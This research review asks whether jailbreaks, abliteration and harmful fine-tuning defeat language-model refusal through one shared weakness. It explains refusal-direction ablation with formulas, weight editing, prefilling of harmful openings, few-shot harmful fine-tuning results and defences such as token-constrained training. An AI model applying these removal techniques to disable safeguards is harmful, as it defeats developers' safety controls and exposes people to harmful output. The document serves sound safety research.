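# Whether jailbreaks, abliteration and harmful fine-tuning exploit the same weakness in language models

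## Refusal training and three ways it fails

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from enormous collections of text, some of which explains how to do harm. Developers therefore train a model before release to decline requests for help in doing harm, a behaviour known as refusal.

Refusal can fail in three ways. In a jailbreak, a user finds a prompt that gets the model to answer a request it would normally refuse. In abliteration, someone with a copy of the model edits out an internal signal that refusal depends on. In harmful fine-tuning, someone trains the model further on new examples until it stops refusing. This report uses that last term even when nobody meant to remove refusal.

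If all three methods exploit the same weakness, one good defence might stop them all. Otherwise, developers need several defences, and progress against jailbreaks is little evidence of progress against the other two. Most of the relevant experiments use open models with 1 to 8 billion weights (the numbers adjusted during training). These models are small by current standards, but researchers can inspect and change their internals.

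### How a model learns to refuse

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, then picks one, appends it and repeats. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, developers adjust the weights until the model predicts existing text well. The result is a base model, which continues text and has had little training that would lead it to refuse requests. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of safety training across languages, compared models at successive stages and found almost no refusals in base models. The same model families refused reliably after instruction tuning, which is training on requests paired with good answers.

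The plainest way to teach refusal is supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect prompts with target answers and adjust the weights to minimise

−Σₜ log p(aₜ | prompt, a₁ … aₜ₋₁),

where aₜ is token number t of the target answer and p is the probability the model gives it. Most of the pairs join an ordinary request to a helpful answer, and a few join a harmful request to a refusal. A few can be enough: *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on models that refuse too much, puts the figure at roughly 5% of the data for safe responses to about 95% of toxic prompts. The formula has no special term for safety. A refusal is one more text to imitate, and the same formula with different target answers will train it away.

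Many developers add a training stage based on comparisons between answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model produces answers and training reinforces those that a separate model, built from human ratings, scores highly. Direct preference optimisation trains on pairs of better and worse answers, without this scoring model. The choice of method makes a large difference. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) used three methods to train base models to refuse, with closely matched data. On 420 harmful prompts, some direct and some disguised, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers 65.5% of the time. Supervised fine-tuning reduced that to 34.3%, supervised fine-tuning with written-out reasoning to 6.7%, and a preference method to 1.2%. All three trained versions also refused more harmless but alarming-sounding prompts, between 34% and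 60% of them, against 6% for the base model.

Commercial practice has since moved away from outright refusal. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained o3 to either comply or refuse, first by supervised fine-tuning and then by reinforcement learning. For GPT-5, OpenAI changed the reward to helpfulness × safety, each scored from 0 to 1. An unsafe answer then earns nothing, however helpful it is, while a safe partial answer can earn more than a bare refusal. Experiments that count refusals suit such a model less well, but when the small open models in this literature refuse, they mostly do so outright.

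### Inside the model

The model turns each token into a vector, a list of typically thousands of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts: attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network called an MLP, which works on each position separately. Both add their output to the vector that was already there:

new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output.

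This running vector is called the residual stream, and each token position has its own. Its values on a particular input are among the model's activations. After the last layer, the model converts the final position's vector into probabilities for the next token.

A direction is a vector r of length one in that same space. If h is the residual stream at some position, the dot product r·h measures how far h points along r, and h − (r·h)r is h with that component removed. Researchers often find a direction by averaging activations over two sets of prompts and subtracting one average from the other. The harmfulness direction tracks whether the model represents a request as harmful. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) showed in 13 open chat models that removing the refusal direction suppresses refusal and adding it induces refusal.

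### What each attack changes

Jailbreaks and prefilling both change a model's input but not its weights. In prefilling, the attacker writes the opening words of the model's answer, and the model continues from there.

Abliteration stops the model from writing along its refusal direction, represented by a unit vector r. An attacker can delete this component from the activations at every layer and position while the model runs, or permanently replace each matrix W that writes to the residual stream with W − rrᵀW. Arditi and colleagues proved that the two methods are equivalent. This report classes abliteration as an attack on activations, even when it changes the weights, because its whole effect is to hold one component of the activations at zero.

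Harmful fine-tuning changes the weights through training. The person doing it specifies only the outputs, and the optimisation determines which internal quantities change to produce them. Identifying those quantities requires measurement.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) defines tampering as any modification of a model's weights or internal representations. This includes abliteration and harmful fine-tuning but not jailbreaks. Tamper resistance is the ability of safeguards to survive such changes. Anyone with a chat window can try a jailbreak, while tampering requires the model's files or a provider that sells fine-tuning.

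None of the three attacks has to supply the knowledge in a harmful answer. This is clearest with abliteration, which uses no examples of harmful answers but produces a model that can write them. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) treats abliterated models as stand-ins for models without safety training for this reason, though it also notes reports that the edit reduces some general ability. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) swapped activations between true and false statements to find where a model stores a fact, then compared the resulting maps before and after instruction tuning. For Llama-3.1-8B, the maps correlated at 0.98 or higher on every set of statements, while the refusal direction differed between the two versions. The facts they tested were innocuous, such as which country a city is in, so extending the result to dangerous knowledge is an inference,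 though a natural one. That inference fails for models whose developers kept the dangerous material out of training, because those models have no such knowledge for the attacks to release.

### Measuring success

Attacks are usually measured by their attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that the model answers harmfully while under attack. Laboratories disagree about what counts as a success. Some search the answer for stock apologies and count a success if they find none. Others have a second language model judge the content or grade it on a scale.

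The choice of measure matters because a model can fail to refuse and still give a useless answer. Hossain and colleagues graded answers from 0 to 1 for how willing, specific and convincing they were. Before any attack, the base version of Mistral-7B scored 0.31 and the instruction-tuned version 0.64, probably because the base version is bad at following any instructions. Comparisons of rates across studies are therefore unreliable, and it is safer to compare attacks or models within one study.

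### The 2023 fine-tuning result

Fine-tuning on very few examples can undo refusal. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on just 10 harmful requests with compliant answers. They then tested the models on 330 other harmful requests and had GPT-4 grade the answers from 1 to 5 (most harmful). The share of answers graded 5 rose from 1.8% to 88.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 50.0% for Llama-2. With 100 examples, the figures were 91.8% and 80.0%. Safety training had used thousands of examples or more. Ten examples cannot have taught the models the contents of hundreds of answers on unrelated subjects, so this result also suggests that the models already had the knowledge.

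The same team found that fine-tuning on harmless data can also make models less safe. One pass through Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers, raised the rate of harmful answers from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. GPT-3.5 Turbo started higher here than in the first experiment because its standing instructions were different. The team suggested that the model may forget its safety training, or that training for helpfulness may conflict with it, but did not decide between the two explanations.

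Fine-tuning on a small amount of harmful data still removes refusal from newer models, while the effect of harmless data now varies from study to study. Hossain and colleagues found at least one highly effective form of tampering for each of 21 open models, and 64 harmful examples were enough on two larger ones, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3-70B. In *Jailbreak-Tuning*, Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) used fine-tuning to remove refusal from closed models as recent as GPT-4.1.

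Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, saw almost no damage from ordinary harmless data. Three Llama and Qwen models trained on a cleaned version of Alpaca scored between 1.00 and 1.13 for harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 4.6 to 4.7 after training on explicitly harmful data. Harmless data that the team built specially to weaken refusal raised the scores to between 2.08 and 2.82. In contrast, *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B after training on school mathematics problems, and Hossain and colleagues also found that ordinary harmless data raised harmfulness. Studies with opposite results both tested Llama-3.1-8B, so the difference probably comes from the data, the training procedure or the scoring.

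### Refusal as a chain

To ask whether three attacks share a cause, one needs some account of what they interrupt. Leong, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *No Two Devils Alike*, divided refusal into three stages for their study of fine-tuning attacks. Splitting the first of these in two gives a chain with four links:

1. The model recognises that the request is harmful.
2. It turns that recognition into a refusal signal.
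3. The signal makes opening words such as "Sorry" or "I cannot" more likely than "Sure".
4. Having begun to refuse, the model completes the refusal and does not drift into an answer.

The split exists because recognition and refusal are partly separate inside real models. In *Knowing without Acting*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) extracted one direction for recognising harm and another for refusing in three models of 7 to 8 billion weights. The two directions were tightly linked in early layers but nearly unrelated in deep ones. *HARC* (2026) likewise found that the harmfulness and refusal directions of Llama-3.1-8B diverge most in its late layers. A model can therefore represent a request as harmful without producing the signal that would make it refuse.

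The chain is a simplification. Links one and two occur across the model's layers before the first word of the answer appears, while links three and four occur as the model generates the answer token by token. Because the model recomputes its activations at every step, a signal that was missing at the start could in principle appear later and stop a harmful answer partway through.

### A strong and a weak hypothesis

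Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) made the best-known argument for a common cause in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They traced fine-tuning attacks and several prompt and decoding attacks to a "shared underlying issue" they called shallow alignment, meaning that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of the output. In the chain, this weakness is at the opening words. Their list of attacks did not include abliteration, but the common-cause hypothesis in this report covers all three failures. The hypothesis has a stronger and a weaker version.

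The strong version of the claim is that a single variable inside the model controls all three. The obvious candidate is the size of the component of the model's activations along the refusal direction. A jailbreak would keep it small, abliteration would set it to zero, and harmful fine-tuning would teach the model not to produce it.

In the weak version, the attacks disrupt the same sequence of steps, but not necessarily at the same point. One may keep the model from recognizing a harmful request, another may block the signal that leads to refusal, and a third may change the opening words of the response. The weakness they share is that the model has no other route to a refusal, so disrupting any one step is enough. Both versions would be wrong if a model had several independent refusal mechanisms, perhaps one for each kind of harm, and different attacks disabled different ones.

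The two are hard to tell apart because a failure at one step affects the steps after it. An attack that stops the model from recognizing harm will also leave the refusal signal low, because nothing triggered it. Four predictions help distinguish the two.

If the strong hypothesis is right, all three attacks should cause the same internal change, and that change should be larger for attacks that succeed more often. The weak hypothesis allows the change to begin in different places. A low refusal signal after every attack would fit both hypotheses, so it is more informative to identify the earliest link that behaves abnormally in each one.

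Reversing that change should also restore refusal, whether the attack was a jailbreak, abliteration or harmful fine-tuning. But Arditi and colleagues could make models refuse even harmless requests by adding the refusal direction, so a large enough addition will produce refusals whatever the attack broke. A fair test adds back about as much as the attack removed and checks that the model still answers ordinary questions.

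If the three attacks exploit the same weakness, models that resist jailbreaks well should also resist the other two attacks well. Some correlation would appear anyway if certain developers did more safety training of every kind. Conversely, a correlation is hard to detect when scores barely vary, as in the tests by Hossain and colleagues, where the undefended models of 7 to 8 billion weights all ended up between 0.86 and 0.90 on the 0-to-1 scale under the worst tampering attack.

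The most practically important prediction is that a defence against one attack also protects against the others. Under the weak hypothesis it may not, because strengthening one part of the refusal mechanism doesn't protect the other parts. But a defence's failure to carry over is informative only if it works against the attack it was designed for, since otherwise it may just be a poor defence. A defence that does carry over may do so by making the model refuse more requests of every kind, including harmless ones.

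## Experiments that remove or add a refusal direction

Abliteration directly changes the component of the activations along the refusal direction, which is the quantity the strong common-cause hypothesis rests on. How strongly abliteration's success supports the hypothesis depends on how researchers pick the direction and how much of the model's refusal behavior that direction controls.

### A direction from two averages

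Arditi and colleagues used a technique known as difference in means. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, recorded the residual stream between the end of the instruction and the start of the answer, and averaged each set. If μ is the average for harmful instructions and ν the average for harmless ones, then

d = μ − ν and r = d / |d|.

The length of d is the distance between the two averages, while r keeps only the direction. Averaging cancels whatever varies in the same way within both sets, such as sentence length, but systematic differences between the sets remain. These include more than refusal, because the harmful prompts are also about crime and violence. The team therefore warned that their direction might represent "harm" or "danger", or have no simple meaning.

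Each layer and token position gives a different candidate for d. Using separate prompts, the team chose the candidate that best suppressed refusal when removed, provided that it also induced refusal when added and barely affected harmless requests. Because they chose the direction for its effect, the evidence is that they found one in every model and that it also worked on prompts they hadn't used to choose it.

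Directional ablation removes the direction by applying the projection h′ = h − (r·h)r to every activation. Suppose the residual stream had three dimensions instead of thousands, with h = (3, 1, 2) and r = (0, 0.6, 0.8). Then r·h = 0 + 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2, and 2.2r = (0, 1.32, 1.76), so h′ = (3, −0.32, 0.24). The new vector has no component along r, since r·h′ = −0.192 + 0.192 = 0. The first coordinate stays the same because it is at right angles to r. The edit would not change an activation such as (3, 1, −0.75), whose component along r is already zero. This is roughly why the edit can have little effect on harmless requests, whose activations have only a small component along r.

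Addition replaces h with h + d, which moves an activation by the distance between the two averages. Subtracting d suppresses refusal of harmful requests about as well as removal does, but it also pushes the activations for harmless requests well outside their normal range. In Llama-3 8B, subtraction raised the model's prediction error on its own ordinary answers from 0.195 to 0.441, while removal raised it only to 0.213.

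### Effects on refusal and on other abilities

The 13 chat models came from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families and had 1.8 to 72 billion weights, so this is one of the few results in the field that extend well beyond small models. Some had preference training and others only fine-tuning. Arditi and colleagues tested them on the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, a public set covering ten categories, including malware, fraud and physical harm. They searched each answer for stock refusal phrases and used another model, Llama Guard 2, to classify the content as safe or unsafe.

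Before the edit, the models refused nearly every request in the test. Removing the refusal direction from Llama-3 8B cut its refusal rate from 95% to 1% and the share of its answers judged safe from 97% to 15%. The safe share stayed higher than the refusal rate largely because some answers neither refused nor did harm. For example, when asked to prove that the Earth is flat, an edited Llama-3 70B explained that it is round.

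In a test on 100 everyday instructions from Alpaca, adding the refusal direction led to refusals of harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

The edit did little harm to most other abilities. Across five tests of knowledge and reasoning, scores fell by less than 1% on average, which in most cases was within the noise. Qwen 7B was the clearest exception, dropping from 48.1 to 41.8 on school mathematics problems. All 13 models also got worse, by 1.0 to 5.9 points, on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods. On the TruthfulQA question of why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, the original Llama-3 8B disputed the premise, while the edited version suggested motives for the cover-up. The edit seems to have made the model less likely to contradict a user as well as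 less likely to refuse.

### Why a causal handle is not the whole mechanism

Arditi and colleagues call the direction "both necessary and sufficient for refusal", based on two interventions. It is necessary in the sense that holding the activations' component along it at zero stops the model from refusing, and sufficient in the sense that adding it to the activations makes the model refuse even harmless requests.

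The paper's data include an exception to the claim that the direction is necessary for refusal. On another set of 159 harmful requests, the edited Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers 79.9% of the time without a system prompt, but only 22.6% of the time with Meta's default system prompt, which tells it to avoid harmful content. For the 70B version, the rates were 62.9% without the prompt and 4.4% with it. The component along r was zero in both conditions, so something else must have held back the harmful answers. Qwen models showed no similar effect. Giving the edited Qwen 7B the Llama-2 system prompt lowered its rate only from 79.2% to 75.5%.

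Sufficiency is also limited, because adding d causes refusal only if the rest of the model responds to it. The team found that in four base models, harmful prompts already produced activations that pointed along the corresponding chat model's refusal direction, while harmless prompts did not. Yet base models rarely refuse. Chat training apparently connected an existing representation to refusal, so refusal depends on that connection as well as on the direction. Further training could in principle break the connection, and the model would then stop refusing even though the component along r still measured its usual size.

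Refusal also depends on processing that happens before the refusal direction. When the team gave an edited Llama-3 8B a list of requests and asked which ones it would reject, it still picked out the harmful ones, though its reasons made little sense. This was a single exchange, but it fits with other evidence that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, cautions that interventions on a refusal vector give causal evidence but may not reveal the whole mechanism.

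Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, studied how adding or subtracting a refusal vector, a procedure known as steering, affects three models of 2 to 8 billion weights. They treated each model as a network of connections between its components and looked for a circuit, a small set of connections that could reproduce the vector's effect while every other connection kept its value from an unsteered run. Roughly a tenth of the connections recovered 85% of the effect (about 900 out of 8,790 in Gemma 2 2B). The vector mostly changed what the attention components passed on, and its effect hardly depended on which tokens they attended to.

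The team also compared three refusal vectors, obtained by different methods, in the two smaller models. Their cosine similarities were only 0.10 to 0.42, where 1 means two vectors point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles. Yet a circuit found for one vector worked for the others, while a random circuit twice the size recovered less than a tenth of the effect. Quite different directions can therefore act through the same mechanism, so finding many refusal directions does not by itself show that there are many mechanisms.

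### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, challenged the idea that refusal depends on a single direction by looking for others. They used optimisation, rather than comparing averages, to search for vectors that would make the model answer harmful requests when removed, without changing its answers to harmless ones, and make it refuse when added. They tested seven models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama-3 families, with 1.5 to 14 billion weights.

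On average, a single optimised direction suppressed refusal about as well as the difference-in-means direction did, but the drop in TruthfulQA score was 40% smaller. Gemma 2 2B scored 55.8 unedited, 47.8 with the difference-in-means direction removed and 51.4 with the optimised one removed. So part of the damage that Arditi and colleagues saw probably came from an imprecise estimate of the direction rather than from the loss of refusal itself.

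The team then searched for whole regions in which every direction controls refusal. Take perpendicular unit vectors b₁ to bₙ. The cone they span is the set of all combinations

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ at least zero and not all of them zero.

In two dimensions, this region is a quarter of a plane. It contains 0.6b₁ + 0.8b₂ but not b₁ − b₂, in which the −b₂ term would counteract the b₁ term. The region is a cone rather than a full subspace because it excludes negative coefficients.

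To test a cone, the researchers drew 256 directions from it and measured the effect of removing each one. They found working cones of up to five dimensions in every model, but the least effective directions in a cone became weaker as its dimension grew, markedly so at five dimensions in Gemma 2 2B. Larger Qwen models supported larger cones, possibly because their residual streams have more numbers per position (5,120 in the 14-billion-parameter model, 1,536 in the smallest). Inducing refusal was easier than suppressing it, and nearly all the directions in the Qwen cones could induce it.

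A cone could still be many views of one mechanism. Perpendicular directions don't interfere with each other at the moment of removal, because if r·v = 0 then

r·(h − (v·h)v) = r·h.

But the following layers compute nonlinear functions of the edited activation, which can change the component along r. For example, Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction at right angles to the difference-in-means direction, and showed that removing either one weakened the other in later layers.

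They therefore proposed a stricter condition, representational independence. Write xₗ for the activation at layer l in a normal run, and xₗ⁻ᵛ for the same activation when v has been missing from every layer up to that point. Two directions u and v are representationally independent if, at every layer considered,

cos(u, xₗ) = cos(u, xₗ⁻ᵛ) and cos(v, xₗ) = cos(v, xₗ⁻ᵘ).

This means that removing either direction leaves the other as strongly present as before throughout the network. The search could only approximate this equality, by penalising departures from it, but it still found several directions that were nearly independent of the difference-in-means direction and of one another. These directions suppressed refusal far better than random vectors did, though each new one was weaker than the last. Adversarial suffixes, which are optimised strings added to a prompt, could suppress at least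 one of them, so prompts alone can affect such directions.

The best evidence for separate mechanisms is that removing several independent directions has a cumulative effect. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of these directions at once steadily raised the attack success rate. Removing four raised it above the rate from removing the difference-in-means direction. Removing several difference-in-means directions taken from different layers did not produce a similar gain.

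This is good evidence against a unique refusal direction, but weaker evidence that the model has several refusal mechanisms. The additive result comes from one model with 2 billion weights. The team optimised all the directions towards the same target answers, and used the difference-in-means direction to produce the harmful and refusing answers, so the search partly depended on the direction it was meant to replace. Their definition of independence covers how strongly each direction is present, not which later components respond to it, so two independent directions could still feed one circuit, as the dissimilar vectors studied by Cheng and colleagues did.

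### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models decline requests for many reasons besides harm. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate difference-in-means direction for each of eleven kinds of refusal in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B. Six kinds concerned harmful content, inappropriate topics or unqualified professional advice. Four concerned requests the model could not sensibly fulfil because they were incomplete, had no determinate answer, needed abilities it lacked or treated it as a person. The last was mistaken refusal of harmless requests.

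The directions differed by more than sampling error. When the team recomputed a direction from fresh prompts of the same kind, its similarity to the original averaged at least 0.96. In Gemma, the similarity between directions for different kinds of prompt ranged from 0.92, for hate speech and help with crimes, to about zero, for incomplete requests and mistaken refusals. The content-related directions clustered together, separately from the four for requests the model could not fulfil.

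Adding any of the directions nevertheless had much the same effect. At the strongest setting in Gemma, each of the eleven made the model refuse at least 92% of the harmful prompts and at least 93% of the benign ones. The manner of refusing varied with the direction. The direction for requests that treat the model as a person always made Gemma cite its limits as a machine, while the direction for incomplete requests mostly made it say that it didn't understand. Joad and colleagues describe the directions as a shared control knob that determines whether the model refuses, while the choice of direction mainly affects how it refuses.

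That description is slightly oversimplified. Near-identical results are unsurprising once a model refuses almost everything, and the directions' effects differed more at lower strengths. Some directions distinguished harmful prompts from benign ones better than others. At one intermediate strength, the direction for requests that treat Gemma as a person and the one for mistaken refusals both produced 95% refusal on harmful prompts, but the first produced 38% on benign prompts and the second 65%.

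Removal gave a very different picture. In Gemma, ten of the eleven directions eliminated 4% or less of the model's refusals, and the best eliminated 14%. In Llama most eliminated between 14% and 33%. A little geometry accounts for part of the contrast with steering. Let u be a unit vector that really controls refusal, let r be a unit vector with cosine similarity c to u, and suppose the activation is ku. Adding ar raises the component along u by ac, so a large a makes up for a small c. Removing r leaves a component of

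k(1 − c²)

along u. If c = 0.5, three quarters of the signal survives, and no choice of strength can change that. Steering is thus a forgiving test that many roughly aligned vectors will pass, while removal shows whether a particular vector captures most of the signal.

The researchers argue that the eleven kinds share a core, because one direction built from a broader pool of prompts eliminated 87% of refusals in Qwen, 70% in Llama and 81% in Gemma. But according to their appendix, those figures come from the best selection of prompts for each model, and directions built from an even mixture of all eleven kinds averaged only 35%, 38% and 46%. In Qwen, the best prompts all came from one safety benchmark, and a different selection from the same benchmark gave a direction that eliminated just 12.5%. The estimate evidently depends heavily on the choice of prompts, and Arditi and colleagues had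 nearly abolished refusal in the same Llama model with a single direction. A weak result from removing one direction is therefore poor evidence of how many mechanisms there are.

Sparse autoencoders provide more direct support for a shared core. These networks rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features drawn from a large dictionary. In Gemma and Llama, Joad and colleagues closely rebuilt each of the eleven directions from features associated with refusal, with average similarities of 0.85 to 0.97. Many of these features recurred across all eleven directions, and others were specific to particular styles or subjects.

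Different types of refusal share a direction only to a limited extent. When the team removed one direction derived from safety refusals, refusals of harmful content mostly vanished, but Gemma still declined 34% to 45% of requests in the four categories it could not sensibly fulfil. The variation among content-related refusals, whose similarities ranged from 0.39 to 0.92, matters more for the common-cause hypothesis, since a model that says it can't see a picture isn't protecting anyone from harm.

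### Newer models that resist removal

In *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, Winninger (2026) repeated the basic experiment on the Qwen 3 family, whose models write out their reasoning before they answer. Removing the difference-in-means direction produced harmful answers to 80% of requests in the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 51% in the 4-billion model, but only 7% in the 8-billion model and 6% in the 14-billion model. Removing five directions found by a different method raised the rates for the two larger models to 73% and 19%. Removing random directions from these two models had no effect.

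Winninger concludes that refusal in larger reasoning models occupies several dimensions. Size alone can't explain this, since Arditi and colleagues disabled refusal in an older Qwen model with 72 billion weights by removing a single direction. The written reasoning may give the model further chances to refuse after the first refusal signal is gone, or the usual procedure may find poor directions in such models. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and Winninger cautions that changing the instructions to the model that grades the answers can change the scores. One direction still mattered more than the others, since the edit worked much less well without it.

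### What "a single direction" can still mean

In most of the open models tested, removing one well-chosen direction stops most refusals of harmful requests, and adding it causes refusals. This shows that a single direction can control refusal, but other directions may also do so, and refusal may not be one-dimensional.

Removing a direction can end refusal even if the strong common-cause hypothesis is false. If jailbreaks, abliteration and harmful fine-tuning all work through one variable, every route to refusal has to pass through that variable. Removing it would then end refusal, but removal can also succeed under other arrangements. Suppose a model refuses when two signals add up to at least 5, and a harmful request normally sets each of them to 3. Deleting either signal ends refusal, so an abliterated model could have lost the first and a jailbroken one the second, with neither attack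 touching what the other had changed. The partly independent directions found by Wollschläger and colleagues make such an arrangement plausible.

A defender of the strong hypothesis could argue that the shared weakness is the combined signal, here the sum of the two, instead of a single direction, since all three attacks might lower that signal.

The weak hypothesis requires only that models lack an adequate backup for the refusal direction. The removal experiments support this for most of the models, though Llama-2 under its standing instructions and the larger Qwen 3 models may have some backup. But these experiments show only that losing the signal along this direction is one way to end refusal. Testing whether jailbreaks and fine-tuning end it the same way requires measuring the signal in models under those attacks. If the signal stays at full strength while the model complies, the single-direction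 version of the strong hypothesis is wrong for that attack.

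## Token-by-token comparisons of aligned and unaligned models

Researchers can also look for a shared weakness by comparing the probabilities a model gives each next token before and after safety training. This needs no theory of the model's internals, and it works for both prompt and fine-tuning attacks. Qi and colleagues based their 2024 argument for a common cause on such comparisons.

### Per-token KL divergence

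The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If the aligned model (the one with safety training) gives token v the probability p(v), and the base model gives it q(v), then

KL = Σ p(v) log [p(v) / q(v)],

summed over every possible token. The result is zero when the models agree completely, and it grows as the aligned model favours tokens that the base model considers unlikely. To get the divergence at position k of an answer, one gives both models the same request and the same first k − 1 tokens of the answer, then compares their predictions for token k.

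Qi and colleagues collected answers to 330 harmful requests from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that no longer refused them. They then measured how far the aligned and unaligned models' predictions diverged at each token of these answers. The divergence at position 20, for example, measures how much safety training still affects the model's predictions after 19 tokens of a harmful answer. For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on, a pattern the team called shallow alignment.

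A small example shows why the pattern matters. Treat a harmful answer as two steps: its first token and everything after it. Suppose the aligned model gives the first token a probability of 0.001 and, once that token is in place, gives the rest a probability of 0.9. The whole answer then has probability

0.001 × 0.9 = 0.0009,

or about 1 in 1,100. If an attacker fixes the first token, as in prefilling, the probability rises to 0.9. Now suppose the base model's figures are 0.7 and 0.95. If each step has only two outcomes, harmful or not, the KL divergence is about 1.20 at the first step and 0.02 at the second. Almost all the difference between the models is at the one step that the attacker can skip.

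Qi and colleagues cite earlier work that found the divergence between base and aligned models also fades over the course of an answer on ordinary text. The fading alone therefore doesn't show that refusal depends on the opening words. Experiments that set those words in advance give better evidence.

### What the opening words control

Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Qi and colleagues started the base model's answers with phrases like these. Base Llama-2-7B answered 68.6% of the requests harmfully without a refusal phrase, and between 2.1% and 16.4% with one, depending on the phrase. For base Gemma-7B, the rate fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. Both models had evidently learned in pretraining that a text that begins by declining seldom goes on to comply. The chat versions gave no harmful answers with any of the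 phrases, so safety training had added a little beyond the opening.

Harmful openings had the opposite effect. With the first five tokens of a harmful answer fixed as its opening, Llama-2-7B-Chat produced harmful content 42.1% of the time, and with the first 40 fixed, 57.0% of the time. Many of its answers were still not harmful, so its later tokens were less compliant than those in the two-step example.

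Qi and colleagues argue that some jailbreaks work in the same way. Attackers usually optimise adversarial suffixes to make the model likely to begin with an opening that agrees to the request, and the model then continues from there. Sampling many answers to the same request may also, by chance, produce one that doesn't start with a refusal.

Ordinary safety training does little to change a model's behaviour beyond the opening of its answer. People who write example answers for supervised fine-tuning don't normally start to explain a crime and then decline, so the model isn't shown how to recover from a harmful opening. In reinforcement learning, once the model opens nearly all its answers to harmful requests with a refusal, harmful openings become too rare for training to penalise what follows them.

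Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) add a mathematical reason why training has little effect on the later tokens of a refusal in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. A base model that has seen the first words of a refusal can already predict the rest fairly well, which leaves little for training to change. They prove that if the model gives each later token a probability above 1 − ε, the squared size of the matrix that links its raw scores to its output probabilities is below 2ε. Updates at those positions are therefore small and stay small over a limited number of training steps.

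However, the proof assumes near-certainty, and the team measured probabilities nearer 0.5 on two Llama base models. At 0.5 the bound is 1, which every distribution satisfies. The theorem describes an idealised case, and real models only tend towards it.

### Fine-tuning, token by token

The same arithmetic applies when someone trains an aligned model on harmful answers. The training loss for a token is −log p, which is 6.9 for a token with probability 0.001 and 0.1 for one with probability 0.9. The gradient of this loss determines how far training moves the weights. Its size with respect to the token's raw score is 1 − p, or 0.999 for the unlikely token and 0.1 for the likely one. The gradient is therefore largest for the opening tokens that safety training had made unlikely.

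Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples. Losses and gradients were largest on the first few tokens, and the model's predictions moved away from the original ones fastest at those positions. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two weight updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

Harmless data produced a similar pattern for a different reason. The chat model had learned to open ordinary answers with a cheerful offer of help, whereas answers in task-specific data often start with the content itself. This mismatch caused large gradients on the opening tokens. On a database-query task, the attack success rate was 13.6% after ten updates and only 14.9% after more than 600. On a conversation-summary task, it was 22.1% after ten updates and 25.5% at the end.

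The team hypothesizes that these early, oversized updates also change how the model begins its refusals. If that is right, harmless data should do less damage when its answers begin the way the model's own answers do. This might explain some of the disagreement between studies of harmless fine-tuning, but it would need a direct test.

The gradient from the first token passes back through every layer, so it could weaken the model's recognition of harm, its refusal signal, or only the last step of turning that signal into words.

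### Protecting the first five tokens

If harmful fine-tuning works mainly by changing the opening, keeping the opening stable should block it. Qi and colleagues designed a training objective that does this. Let ρ be a token's current probability divided by its probability in the original aligned model. The objective multiplies that token's usual gradient by

w = 2 / (1 + ρ^β),

where β sets the strength of the constraint. At the start ρ = 1, so w = 1 and training proceeds normally. Suppose training has made a token ten times as likely as it was. With β = 2, the weight falls to 2/101, or about 0.02, and learning on that token almost stops. With β = 0.1 it falls only to 0.89. The team used strong constraints on the first five tokens and the weak value of 0.1 on the rest.

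After training on harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat had an attack success rate of 88.9% with the ordinary objective and 4.6% with the constrained one. For Gemma-1.1-7B, the rates were 81.6% and 1.9%. In two other fine-tuning attacks on the Llama model, the constraint reduced the success rate from 79.5% to 8.1% and from 90.9% to 10.9%.

Qi and colleagues also applied a single strength to the whole answer to check whether the first five tokens were the important ones. The table gives their results for Llama-2-7B-Chat from separate runs of harmful fine-tuning and training on school mathematics.

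| Constraint | Attack success after harmful fine-tuning | Accuracy after mathematics training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 41.7% |
| Strong on the first five tokens, weak afterwards | 4.6% | 37.4% |
| Weak throughout | 86.2% | 39.4% |
| Moderate throughout | 7.2% | 34.8% |
| Strong throughout | 0.5% | 2.1% |

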